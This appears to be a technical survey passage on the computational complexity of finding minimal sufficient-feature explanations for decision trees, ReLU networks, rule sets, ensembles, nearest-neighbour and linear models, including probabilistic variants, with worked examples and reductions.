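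| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3} | {3} | (0, 0, 1) | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} | {1} | none | |

In the second row, {1}, {2} and {3} are all smallest hitting sets, and the solver happened to return {2}. If it had returned {1}, the algorithm would have finished after two checks. In the last row, {1} is the only hitting set with one feature, so the solver must return it.

Every set in Γ is contrastive, so any sufficient set must share a feature with each of them. Since h is a smallest set that does this, no sufficient set can be smaller than h. If h is itself sufficient, it is therefore a smallest explanation. The algorithm terminates because each new set shares no feature with the current h, while every set already in Γ does. No set can therefore enter Γ twice, and there are only finitely many sets.

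The first counterexample in the table changes more features than it needs to. Setting feature 3 back to 1 gives (0, 0, 1), which still gets class 0, so the algorithm could have added {1, 2} instead of {1, 2, 3}. Checking each such change takes only one run of the model. The solver has fewer ways to hit a smaller set, so the algorithm usually needs fewer rounds. Here it would need at most three checks instead of four.

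Step 2 is itself NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends solving it with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many logical conditions in a list as possible, or with mixed-integer programming. A neural network verifier carries out step 3. For text classifiers, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) tried two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify.

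The same scheme solves other problems where listing the sets to hit would take too long. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (2011) applies it to finding the fewest vertices whose removal breaks every cycle in a graph. A graph can have exponentially many cycles, but checking whether any remain, and producing one if so, takes polynomial time. Even so, the generic algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For a neural network, the check is also hard.

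### Lower bounds on the size of an explanation

In every round, the size of h is a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, because every sufficient set must hit every set in Γ. The bound never falls, since adding a set to Γ cannot make its smallest hitting set smaller. In the table, the bound is 0 in the first round and 1 from then on.

If we stop the implicit hitting set algorithm early, we have only a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, because h becomes sufficient only in the last round. Stopping the deletion algorithm early leaves a sufficient set, but we don't know how much larger it is than the smallest one. Running both gives a range for the smallest size. If deletion has found a sufficient set of 7 features and the lower bound is 5, that set is at most 7/5 times the smallest possible size.

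Contrastive sets that have no features in common give a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set without a hitting set solver. If there are k of them, a sufficient set must contain a different feature from each, so it has at least k features. For example, the three-feature function's decision at (0, 1, 1) changes if feature 2 alone changes, giving (0, 0, 1), or if feature 3 alone changes, giving (0, 1, 0). These two inputs prove that {2} and {3} are contrastive sets. Since the sets are disjoint, no explanation has fewer than two features, and {2, 3} is a smallest one.

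*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) computes a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation from contrastive sets of one and two features. Testing a single feature takes one query, which tends to be quick because the verifier can vary only that feature. Any feature that is a contrastive set by itself must be in the explanation. The algorithm then tests the remaining features in pairs. A 784-pixel image has up to 306,936 pairs, so the bound improves quickly at first and slowly later.

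Finding the fewest features that hit every contrastive pair is the vertex cover problem from graph theory, with features as points and pairs as the lines between them. The lower bound on explanation size is the number of single features plus the size of the smallest vertex cover. Solving vertex cover exactly is NP-hard, so for large inputs Bassan and Katz suggest a greedy method that repeatedly picks a pair not yet hit and adds both its features to the cover. The picked pairs share no features, so any cover needs at least one feature from each, and the number of picked pairs is a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest cover. The greedy cover has twice that many features, so its size can exceed the minimum and is not a valid lower bound.

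The contrastive sets also reduce the number of queries the deletion algorithm needs. It can skip the query for any feature that forms a contrastive set by itself and simply keep that feature, and once it has removed one member of a contrastive pair, it must keep the other.

Bassan and Katz tested this on two networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, one for MNIST digits and one for Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For each network, they chose the 100 images on which it was least confident. After an hour per image, the explanations were on average at most 1.61 times the lower bound for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. Since they used the greedy method, these figures are guarantees only if they counted the pairs and not the features in the cover. The clothing network tended to have larger explanations than the digit network despite its better ratio, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that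 an explanation is short.

### Proving that an explanation is the smallest

One counterexample per feature is enough to show that a sufficient set is subset-minimal. To show that a sufficient set of k features is the smallest, we must rule out every set of k − 1 features, including those that share no features with it. Sometimes k counterexamples are enough for this too, because they give k disjoint contrastive sets, as they did at (0, 1, 1). But often there are far fewer than k disjoint contrastive sets.

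The bound is extremely loose for a majority vote over 21 features. When every feature is 1, we must change at least 11 of them to change the decision. Two disjoint contrastive sets would need 22 features, so we can never find more than one. The bound is therefore 1, while the smallest explanation has 11 features.

The implicit hitting set algorithm reaches 11, but only after a very large number of rounds. It cannot stop while some set of ten features hits everything in Γ, so for each set of ten, Γ must include a contrastive set contained in the other 11 features. Every contrastive set here has at least 11 features, so this one must consist of exactly those 11. Each of the 352,716 sets of ten features therefore needs its own counterexample. The deletion algorithm finds a smallest explanation of the same decision in 21 checks, but its output does not prove that the explanation is the smallest.

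The same count applies to any method that gets information about the model only through sufficiency checks and their counterexamples. For any ten of the features, we can modify the majority vote so that it also accepts the input where exactly those ten are 1. Those ten are then the only sufficient set of ten features. There are 352,716 of these modified models, and each check on the original majority vote, with any counterexample it returns, can rule out at most one of them. A method that makes fewer checks therefore cannot rule out a ten-feature explanation.

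A method that reads the model's weights could determine that all 21 features count equally and that 11 votes are needed, and so give the answer without calling a solver. The 352,716 checks are needed only if the method treats the model as a black box.

### What Σ₂ᵖ-hardness rules out

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could find a smallest explanation for every ReLU network and every input. Comparing the size of its output with k would then decide whether an explanation of size at most k exists. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so every problem in Σ₂ᵖ could be solved in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

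Problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle have a symmetry that Σ₂ᵖ problems do not seem to have. If such an algorithm can answer a question, it can answer the opposite question by swapping "yes" and "no". The opposites of Σ₂ᵖ questions form a class called Π₂ᵖ, whose questions begin with "for all" and continue with "there is". If such an algorithm could always find a smallest explanation, the two classes would be equal, and all the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into the second. So no such algorithm exists unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

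This result covers any NP question the algorithm might ask, including questions about the weights, and not just sufficiency checks. However, each question must have polynomial length. Without that limit, one call would be enough, because we could write the whole problem as a single exponentially long formula with a separate condition for each possible set S. The result also doesn't apply to a solver that handles "there is, for all" questions directly, since that would be an oracle for Σ₂ᵖ.

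The literature often claims more than Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies. Ignatiev and colleagues write that a cardinality-minimal explanation requires "a worst-case exponential number of calls" in the general case, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* derives the same conclusion from Σ₂ᵖ-hardness. But an algorithm that needed only n^(log₂ n) calls would be consistent with everything that Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies, although nobody has found one. This function grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 784, it is about 2⁹², compared with 2⁷⁸⁴.

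Known algorithms for finding a smallest explanation, such as trying every set or collecting contrastive sets, are exponential, and so is any method restricted to sufficiency checks. Nobody has proved that every algorithm must be exponential. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P and we could find smallest explanations in polynomial time without an oracle.

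Hardness also rules out short certificates in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The claim that no set of k − 1 features is sufficient has the form "for all sets, there is an input", and deciding whether it is true is Π₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. If every true claim of this form had a polynomial-length certificate checkable in polynomial time, even with an NP oracle, Π₂ᵖ would again equal Σ₂ᵖ, which would collapse the hierarchy.

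Finding an explanation that is nearly the smallest is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n features, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to get within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size, for any fixed ε > 0. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, the deletion algorithm will return explanations that exceed the smallest size by more than this factor on some networks, even if we use an NP oracle to choose the deletion order in polynomial time.

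These results all concern the worst case over all networks and inputs. The implicit hitting set algorithm can still finish quickly on a particular decision, as it did on the three-feature example, and a lower bound can still show that a particular explanation is close to the smallest.

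## Decision trees and neural networks, where the smallest explanation is harder to find

The implicit hitting set algorithm finds contrastive sets one counterexample at a time, because there is usually no list of them to start from. For a decision tree, we can write the list down directly. A decision tree starts at the root and tests one feature at a time, following the branch that matches each answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. An input's class can change only if the input reaches a leaf with a different class, so these leaves cover every way the decision could change.

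### Reading the contrastive sets off the leaves

Take an input x and a leaf ℓ whose class is not f(x). Let D(ℓ) be the set of features on which x departs from the path to ℓ, meaning the features whose value in x fails at least one test on that path. Then:

S is sufficient exactly when S shares a feature with D(ℓ) for every leaf ℓ of another class.

If S contains a feature from D(ℓ), every input that agrees with x on S fails a test on the path to ℓ and reaches a different leaf. If this is true for every leaf whose class differs from x's, every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class as x.

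Now suppose S misses D(ℓ) for some leaf. We can keep x's values everywhere else and give the features in D(ℓ) values that pass the tests. The resulting input agrees with x on S and reaches ℓ, so S is not sufficient. (Some trees contain paths that no input can follow, such as one that asks whether age is above 60 after finding that it is below 30. We have to discard the leaves of such paths first.)

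A decision tree on four yes-or-no features tests features 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order until it finds a 0, and accepts if all four are 1. If the first 0 is feature 4 or feature 3, it tests feature 2 next and accepts only if that is 1. If the first 0 is feature 2, it tests feature 1 and accepts only if that is 1. If only feature 1 is 0, it rejects. The tree accepts the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and has four rejecting leaves.

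| Path to the rejecting leaf | Features on which the input departs |
|---|---|
| 4 = 0, 2 = 0 | {2, 4} |
| 4 = 1, 3 = 0, 2 = 0 | {2, 3} |
| 4 = 1, 3 = 1, 2 = 0, 1 = 0 | {1, 2} |
| 4 = 1, 3 = 1, 2 = 1, 1 = 0 | {1} |

Every sufficient set must contain feature 1 because of the last row. The other rows then require either feature 2 or both 3 and 4, so the subset-minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}.

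To check whether S is sufficient, we check whether it contains at least one feature from the set for each leaf of another class. Barceló and colleagues do this in linear time without writing the sets down. They delete every branch that contradicts the values of x on S and check whether any leaf of another class is still reachable. Their method also works for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again. A diagram can have exponentially many paths, so listing one set per path could take far too long, but following the remaining branches is still fast.

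Since the check is fast, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove this for decision trees in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, along with many results for other models. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give an algorithm for tables of data that avoids repeating the whole check for each feature, and it works equally well on the leaf sets. It keeps a counter for each set of how many of the set's features are still in S. Removing a feature lowers the counters of the sets that contain it. If a counter reaches 0, the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counters.

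| Feature tested | {2, 4} | {2, 3} | {1, 2} | {1} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | keep 1, restore the counters |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | remove 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | keep 3, restore the counters |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | keep 4, restore the counters |

The output is {1, 3, 4}, but testing the features in the opposite order gives {1, 2}. The running time is proportional to the number of features times the number of sets, which is about the time it takes to write the sets down.

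### A graph problem inside the tree

Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree's decision has a sufficient set of at most k features, even though the sets to hit are all known. They reduce from the dominating set problem for directed graphs without cycles, which is also NP-complete. That problem is to decide whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices such that every vertex outside the set has an arrow coming in from a vertex inside it.

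The reduction turns any such graph into a tree with one yes-or-no feature per vertex:

1. Number the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. This is possible because the graph has no cycles.
2. Build a trunk that tests the features from the highest number to the lowest for as long as the answer is 1, and accepts at the end.
3. Wherever the trunk finds that feature i is 0, test the vertices with an arrow into i, one by one. Accept as soon as one of them is 1, and reject if none is.
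4. Ask for an explanation of the input in which every feature is 1.

The four-feature tree above comes from the graph with arrows 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 2 → 4. Vertex 3's only incoming arrow is from vertex 2, so if feature 3 is 0, the tree tests feature 2. Vertex 1 has no incoming arrows, so if feature 1 is 0, the tree rejects immediately.

Each vertex i produces exactly one rejecting leaf. On the path to that leaf, feature i and all features with an arrow into i are 0, and every other feature tested is 1. The all-ones input therefore differs from the path on i and the vertices with an arrow into i. A set S contains at least one of these features exactly when it contains i or a vertex that dominates i. S is sufficient exactly when this holds for every i, so the sufficient sets are the dominating sets. In the example, {1, 2} is the smallest dominating set, and {1, 3, 4} is a larger one from which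 no vertex can be dropped.

The numbering in step 1 matters. Suppose the graph also had an arrow from 4 to 2, creating a cycle. When the trunk reached vertex 2, it would already have found that feature 4 is 1. The extra test of feature 4 would always succeed, so the rejecting leaf for vertex 2 would be unreachable and its condition would disappear from the list.

The tree has at most one test per vertex and one per arrow, so we can build it in polynomial time. This completes the reduction and shows that the problem is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because we can guess a set and check it in linear time.

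Ordyniak and colleagues reduce from the hitting set problem. Given any collection of sets, they build a tree that accepts an input exactly when its 1s form one of the sets, then ask for a smallest explanation of why the tree rejects the all-zeros input. Each accepting leaf corresponds to one set in the collection, and the explanation must include a feature from every set. Finding a smallest explanation stays NP-hard even if every path tests the features in the same order.

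In practice, we can give the leaf sets to an integer programming solver. For the example, it would minimise s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, where each sᵢ is 0 or 1, subject to s₂ + s₄ ≥ 1, s₂ + s₃ ≥ 1, s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1 and s₁ ≥ 1. One call to the solver is enough because every constraint is known from the start.

These running times are relative to the size of the tree, and some functions need very large trees. Every subset-minimal contrastive set C must equal D(ℓ) for some leaf ℓ, because changing exactly the features in C so that the decision changes leads to a leaf ℓ of another class. D(ℓ) lies inside C and is itself contrastive, so the two sets must be equal. For a majority vote over 21 features, the input with every feature equal to 1 has 352,716 subset-minimal contrastive sets, so a decision tree for this function needs at least that many rejecting leaves, while a neural network needs only one unit.

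### Networks can compute any formula

The hardness results for neural networks rest on the fact that a small ReLU network can compute any logical formula. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With inputs of 0 and 1, the basic operations are:

- NOT a is max(0, 1 − a).
- a AND b AND c is max(0, a + b + c − 2), which is 1 if all three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.
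- a OR b is NOT (NOT a AND NOT b).

Barceló and colleagues use this construction to show that checking sufficiency for networks is coNP-complete. They reduce from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula is true for every assignment of its variables. They build the network for the formula and run it on the all-zeros input. If the network rejects, the formula is not always true. If it accepts, the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is a sufficient explanation of that decision.

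Finding a subset-minimal explanation is at least as hard as this check, but takes only one call to an NP oracle per feature.

### Why the smallest explanation of a network is harder still

To show that finding the smallest explanation is hard, Barceló and colleagues reduce from shortest implicant core, which Christopher Umans proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem takes a formula that is an OR of several terms, where each term is an AND of conditions such as "a is 1" or "b is 0". The last term is called the core, and meeting all its conditions makes the formula true. The question is whether some set of at most k of those conditions is enough, whatever values the other variables take.

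Umans's problem is close to asking for a small sufficient set, but a network's input has a value for every variable, including those that aren't in the core. A sufficient set can therefore use variables that an answer to Umans's problem cannot.

For example, take four data bits p, q, r and s and two selector bits c and d, where 00 selects p, 01 selects q, 10 selects r and 11 selects s. The formula is true when the selected bit is 1, and its core is "p, q, r and s are all 1". With k = 3 the answer to Umans's question is no, because if we fix only three data bits, the selectors can pick the fourth. But any input to the network also sets c and d. If both are 0, then c, d and p form a sufficient set of three features. Other values of c and d cause the same problem with a different data bit.

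The reduction solves this by copying the variables outside the core k + 1 times. In the example, this gives four pairs of selectors that share the same four data bits, and the network accepts only if every pair selects a 1. A set of three features can include selectors from at most three pairs, so at least one pair is left free. That pair can select any data bit, so a sufficient set would have to fix all four data bits, which is more than three features. The network now has no sufficient set of three features, which matches the answer to Umans's question.

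The general argument works the same way. It uses k + 1 copies of the formula φ, joined with AND, each with its own variables outside the core.

- If k or fewer core conditions make φ true, they make every copy true, so they form a sufficient set for the network.
- If the network has a sufficient set of k or fewer features, at least one copy has none of its own variables in that set. Only the core conditions in the set can be making this copy true, so they also make φ true.

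We can assume that k is smaller than the number of conditions in the core, since otherwise the answer is trivially yes. The copying therefore increases the size of the formula only polynomially. Barceló and colleagues also note that all their hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers.

These proofs use features that are 0 or 1. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* extends the result to continuous inputs. The problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ because we can specify a counterexample by which ReLU units are active, without giving real numbers. Once we know that, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check whether such a counterexample exists.

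### Rule lists, ensembles and other models

A decision set is a list of if-then rules that all give the same class, plus a default class for inputs that match no rule. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that decision sets are harder to explain than trees, though they look simpler. The difficulty depends on which class the input got. If it got the default class, a sufficient set of features must contradict every rule, so each rule gives one set of features that it must hit, just as each leaf of a tree does. Checking sufficiency is then fast, but finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard.

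If an input matched a rule, a set of its features is sufficient when fixing them guarantees that at least one rule applies, though not always the same one. When no features are fixed, checking this means deciding whether the rules cover every possible input, which is coNP-complete even if no rule has more than three conditions. Even a subset-minimal explanation is therefore hard to find for these decisions. Decision lists, which apply the first matching rule and can mix classes, are at least as hard to explain because they can express any decision set.

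Ensembles of trees that take a majority vote, as random forests do, lose the advantage of single trees. Ordyniak and colleagues show this by encoding the problem of finding t vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. Each vertex has a feature, which is set to 1 to choose that vertex. For every unconnected pair, many small trees vote against any input that chooses both vertices. For every vertex, one tree votes in favour if the input chooses it. Extra trees that always vote against set the threshold so that the ensemble accepts an input exactly when the chosen vertices are all connected to each other and number at least t.

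The ensemble rejects the all-zeros input, and the empty set is sufficient for this rejection exactly when the graph has no such group. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient is coNP-complete, even when each tree tests at most two features. If there are only a few trees, we can merge them into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf. Merging three trees with 50 leaves each gives at most 125,000 leaves, but merging 20 such trees can give about 10³⁴.

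In a monotone model, raising a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection. We can therefore check whether a set of features explains an accepted input by setting every other feature to its lowest value, or to its highest for a rejected input, and running the model once. Finding a subset-minimal explanation then takes one run per feature. Finding the smallest explanation is still hard, because the hard examples that Ordyniak and colleagues build for decision sets are monotone. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if sensors 1 and 2 are both on, or 1 and 3, or 1 and 4. If all four are off, {1} and {2, 3, 4} are both subset-minimal explanations of the silence. Finding the smallest one for an arbitrary list of combinations is the hitting set problem again.

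A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority class among the k training examples closest to it. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard for every odd k. Whether a subset-minimal explanation is easy to find depends on k and on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, finding one takes polynomial time.

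For a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two inputs differ, checking whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction takes polynomial time when k = 1. For each training example y of another class, the check copies y's values into the free features and runs the classifier to see whether the prediction changes. If any setting of the free features makes y the nearest example, copying y's values does, because matching y on a feature favours y over every other example at least as much as any other value would. When k = 3, two examples of the other class have to be close at the same time, and they may have different values for the free features. The check is then already NP-hard.

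We can also ask for a guarantee that covers only the rows of a dataset, as Marques-Silva and colleagues do. Each row of another class differs from the input on some set of features, so the problem has the same form as for a tree, with rows in place of leaves. In one of their examples, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) with class 1, the dataset has seven rows, and the subset-minimal explanations are {1} and {2, 4}. When they add the nine missing combinations of values, {1} is no longer sufficient because (1, 0, 1, 1) has class 0, and the explanations become {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The method is fast and needs no access to the model's internals, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the dataset.

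| Model | Sufficiency check | Subset-minimal explanation | Smallest explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | linear time | polynomial time | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues; Ordyniak and colleagues |
| decision set or list | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard | Ordyniak and colleagues |
| majority vote of trees | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard | Ordyniak and colleagues |
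| monotone model | one run | one run per feature | NP-complete | hard cases from Ordyniak and colleagues |
| k nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard | *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* |
| 1 nearest neighbour, Hamming distance | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard | *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* |
| 3 nearest neighbours, Hamming distance | NP-hard | hard | NP-hard | *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* |
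| ReLU network | coNP-complete | one oracle call per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| any model, relative to a dataset | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard | Marques-Silva and colleagues |

For decision sets, decision lists and tree ensembles, the problem of finding the smallest explanation is also in Σ₂ᵖ, but Ordyniak and colleagues don't prove that it is complete for that class.

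For the decision trees, monotone models and datasets in the table, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is trivial, but finding a smallest explanation is still NP-hard. The gap in difficulty between subset-minimal and smallest explanations can therefore come entirely from choosing among sets of features. A faster verifier would speed up the search for either kind on a neural network, but it would not remove this part of the problem. Linear models are an exception. If we free their features in order, starting with the one that could move the score least towards the threshold, and stop before the decision could change, the features left always form a smallest explanation.

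*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* gives similar evidence for networks. It considers a weaker kind of sufficiency, where we replace the free features with fixed baseline values, such as black pixels, and require only that the resulting input keeps the original class. Checking a set then takes a single run of the network. Finding the smallest such set is still NP-complete, and even getting within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of its size is NP-hard for every fixed ε > 0. Under this definition, adding features to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, so the deletion algorithm does not come with its usual guarantee. For example, if a network computes whether two features differ, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), the empty set passes the check but the set containing only the first feature fails.

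*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* reports that integer programming and SAT solvers computed explanations for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers in under two minutes, even when the problem was NP-hard. The datasets had hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

### Settling for an approximation, or for small explanations

An explanation close to the smallest may be good enough. For a tree, a greedy method repeatedly adds the feature that hits the most leaf sets not yet hit. With m leaf sets, its output is at most 1 + ln m times the smallest size, or about 8 times for m = 1,000. No polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better in general unless P = NP, because the hitting set problem has this limit and the reduction by Ordyniak and colleagues preserves sizes exactly. For ReLU networks, the limit is the much larger factor n^(1/2 − ε). Requiring an explanation to hold for only a given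 fraction of inputs doesn't help with trees either. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that the smallest size is then extremely hard to approximate, unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm (one only slightly slower than polynomial).

The smallest explanation can be hard to find even when it is small. For a tree with 100 features, trying every set of three takes 161,700 checks, but trying every set of six takes about 1.2 billion. Ideally, the size k would affect only a constant factor in the running time and not the exponent of n. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely. For networks, decision lists and tree ensembles, even checking whether a small set is sufficient is hard, since the check is already coNP-complete for the empty set.

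Limiting the size of the model helps more. Two features are interchangeable if fixing either one rules out the same leaves of other classes. If a tree has only m such leaves, we need to consider at most 2ᵐ − 1 kinds of feature, and a smallest explanation never has more than m features. With ten leaves, that is at most 1,023 kinds, even if the tree tests thousands of features. Ordyniak and colleagues extend this to ensembles with few trees, each with few leaves of one class, and to decision lists with few rules.

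## Explanations that hold only with high probability or only for realistic inputs

Even the smallest sufficient set may be too large for a person to use. Psychological studies suggest that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five that interact (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, 2026). In the paper's example, a bank approves a loan, and a strict explanation has to fix six facts about the applicant, including account age, citizenship and employment. If we fix only income and the debt-to-income ratio, 2% of the applicants who match on both get a different decision. Many people would accept that error rate for an explanation with only two features.

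The reduction can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the input. Feature 1 has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the model accepts when the total reaches 1,250. Every subset-minimal explanation consists of feature 1 and 250 others. But if we fix only feature 1 and set the rest by coin flips, about 500 of them will be 1, and the model accepts with probability above 0.999999. The strict explanation includes the other 250 features only to rule out inputs that coin flips would almost never produce.

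A set S is δ-sufficient for the decision f(x) when

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. If δ = 1 and every allowed input has some chance of occurring, this is ordinary sufficiency. We can fix δ and look for the smallest set, or fix the number of features and look for the set with the highest probability.

The guarantee depends on the distribution of z, so an explanation that holds with probability 0.999999 under one distribution can fail for almost all inputs under another. Most theoretical results assume that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. If each of the 999 light features is instead 1 for only 20% of inputs, about 200 of them will be 1, well short of 250, so fixing feature 1 alone almost never leads to acceptance.

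### Adding a feature can weaken the explanation

Take two independent features, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the input (1, 1). The table shows which of the nine inputs get the same class as (1, 1).

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | same | different | same |
| Feature 1 = 1 | different | same | different |
| Feature 1 = 2 | same | different | same |

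With no features fixed, five of the nine inputs get the same class, so the probability is 5/9. If we fix feature 1 at 1, only the middle row remains, and the probability falls to 1/3. Fixing feature 2 instead leaves the middle column, and the probability is again 1/3. Fixing both gives probability 1.

With δ = 0.5, the empty set is therefore δ-sufficient, but neither {1} nor {2} is. Upward closure fails, so the deletion algorithm fails too. It starts from both features, cannot remove either one alone, and outputs {1, 2}, although the empty set is enough.

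The same thing can happen with yes-or-no features, but only if there are at least three. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the input is (1, 1, 1) and the classifier returns 1 unless exactly two of the three features are 1. The probability that it returns 1 is 5/8 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with one or two features fixed, and 1 with all three fixed.

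### Three kinds of minimality

For strict explanations, a sufficient set that passes every single-removal test is subset-minimal. Without upward closure, we have to distinguish three kinds of minimality:

- A δ-sufficient set is locally minimal if removing any one feature leaves a set that is not δ-sufficient.
- It is subset-minimal if no proper subset is δ-sufficient.
- It is cardinality-minimal if no δ-sufficient set has fewer features.

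Every subset-minimal set is also locally minimal. In the grid example with δ = 0.5, {1, 2} is locally minimal, but only the empty set is minimal in the other two senses.

A single pass of the deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee even local minimality. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents the single pass as computing a locally minimal set, but the proof that one pass is enough relies on upward closure. If we change the grid so that (1, 0) also gets the same class as (1, 1), and keep δ = 0.5, the single pass can fail. If the algorithm tests feature 1 first, it finds that {2} has probability 1/3 and keeps feature 1. It then finds that {1} has probability 2/3 and removes feature 2. The output is {1}, but the empty set also has probability 2/3, so {1} isn't locally minimal.

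Repeating the pass until no single feature can be removed fixes this and takes at most n(n + 1)/2 checks. The result is locally minimal but may not be subset-minimal. A locally minimal set of 20 features has over a million subsets that omit two or more features, and any of them might be δ-sufficient.

### Why decision trees become hard to explain

On a decision tree, we can compute the probability exactly by counting inputs. Each input reaches one leaf, and the number of inputs that reach a given leaf is the product of the number of values its path allows for each feature. Izza and colleagues use a tree over three features with 4, 4 and 2 values. Fixing feature 3 leaves 16 inputs, of which 15 reach accepting leaves (3, 3 and 9) and one reaches a rejecting leaf. The probability of acceptance is 15/16, so {3} is enough for δ = 0.93, while the strict explanation {1, 3} has two features.

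Checking whether a given set of features is δ-sufficient for a decision tree is fast, but Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree unless P = NP. When δ = 1, the deletion algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

Their proof starts from a question about formulas made of clauses, each an OR of at most two conditions. Some variables have fixed values and the others are random, and the question is whether some of the fixed variables can be freed without lowering the expected number of true clauses. Fixing a variable satisfies the clauses that require that value but can make those that require the opposite value less likely to be true, so the effect of freeing one variable depends on which others are already free. They show that this question is NP-hard, and then build a tree whose probability of acceptance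 equals the expected share of true clauses. Deciding whether some of the tree's fixed features can be freed without lowering that probability is therefore NP-hard too.

In this result, δ is part of the input and can differ from one tree to the next. The paper leaves open whether subset-minimal sets are also hard to find for a fixed δ, such as 0.95. It does prove that finding a cardinality-minimal set is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0.

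Kozachinskiy's result on approximation shows that even very crude estimates of the smallest size are hard to compute. For example, one tree with 10,000 features might have a set of 10 features with probability at least 0.75, while in another with as many features, no set of fewer than 9,990 reaches even 0.25. Unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell two such cases apart as the trees grow.

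However, Izza and colleagues report that the locally minimal sets they computed for decision trees and other simple classifiers were subset-minimal in all but rare cases. A solver can test whether a given set is subset-minimal by searching for a δ-sufficient proper subset of it.

### Models where the search stays manageable

Two restrictions on the tree allow polynomial-time algorithms again. The first is that, for every node, at most a constant number c of features appear both below it and elsewhere in the tree. Arenas and colleagues can then find even a cardinality-minimal set in polynomial time. Their algorithm works up from the leaves, recording at each node the best probability for each number of fixed features and each choice of which shared features to fix. There are at most 2ᶜ choices of shared features, so the records stay small.

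The other restriction is monotonicity. In a monotone model that accepts an input, fixing a feature at 1 can only raise the probability of acceptance, and fixing one at 0 can only lower it. We can therefore free every feature that is 0. Upward closure holds among the remaining features, so the deletion algorithm works. It finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any monotone model whose accepted inputs we can count quickly, including monotone trees. A cardinality-minimal set remains hard to find for these trees when δ = 1, and the paper leaves open whether it is hard for every fixed δ below 1.

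For linear models, choosing the features is easy but computing the probability is hard, the reverse of trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues work through a model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5, which accepts the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) with a total of 6. For an accepted input, they score each feature by how much the total would fall if its value were flipped, so the scores here are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing feature 1 gives probability 1/2, adding feature 3 gives 7/8, and adding feature 4 gives 1. Fixing feature 2 along with feature 1 instead would lower the probability from 1/2 to 3/8, so upward closure fails even for linear models. But if the free features are fair coin flips, fixing the k features with the highest scores always gives the highest probability for that k.

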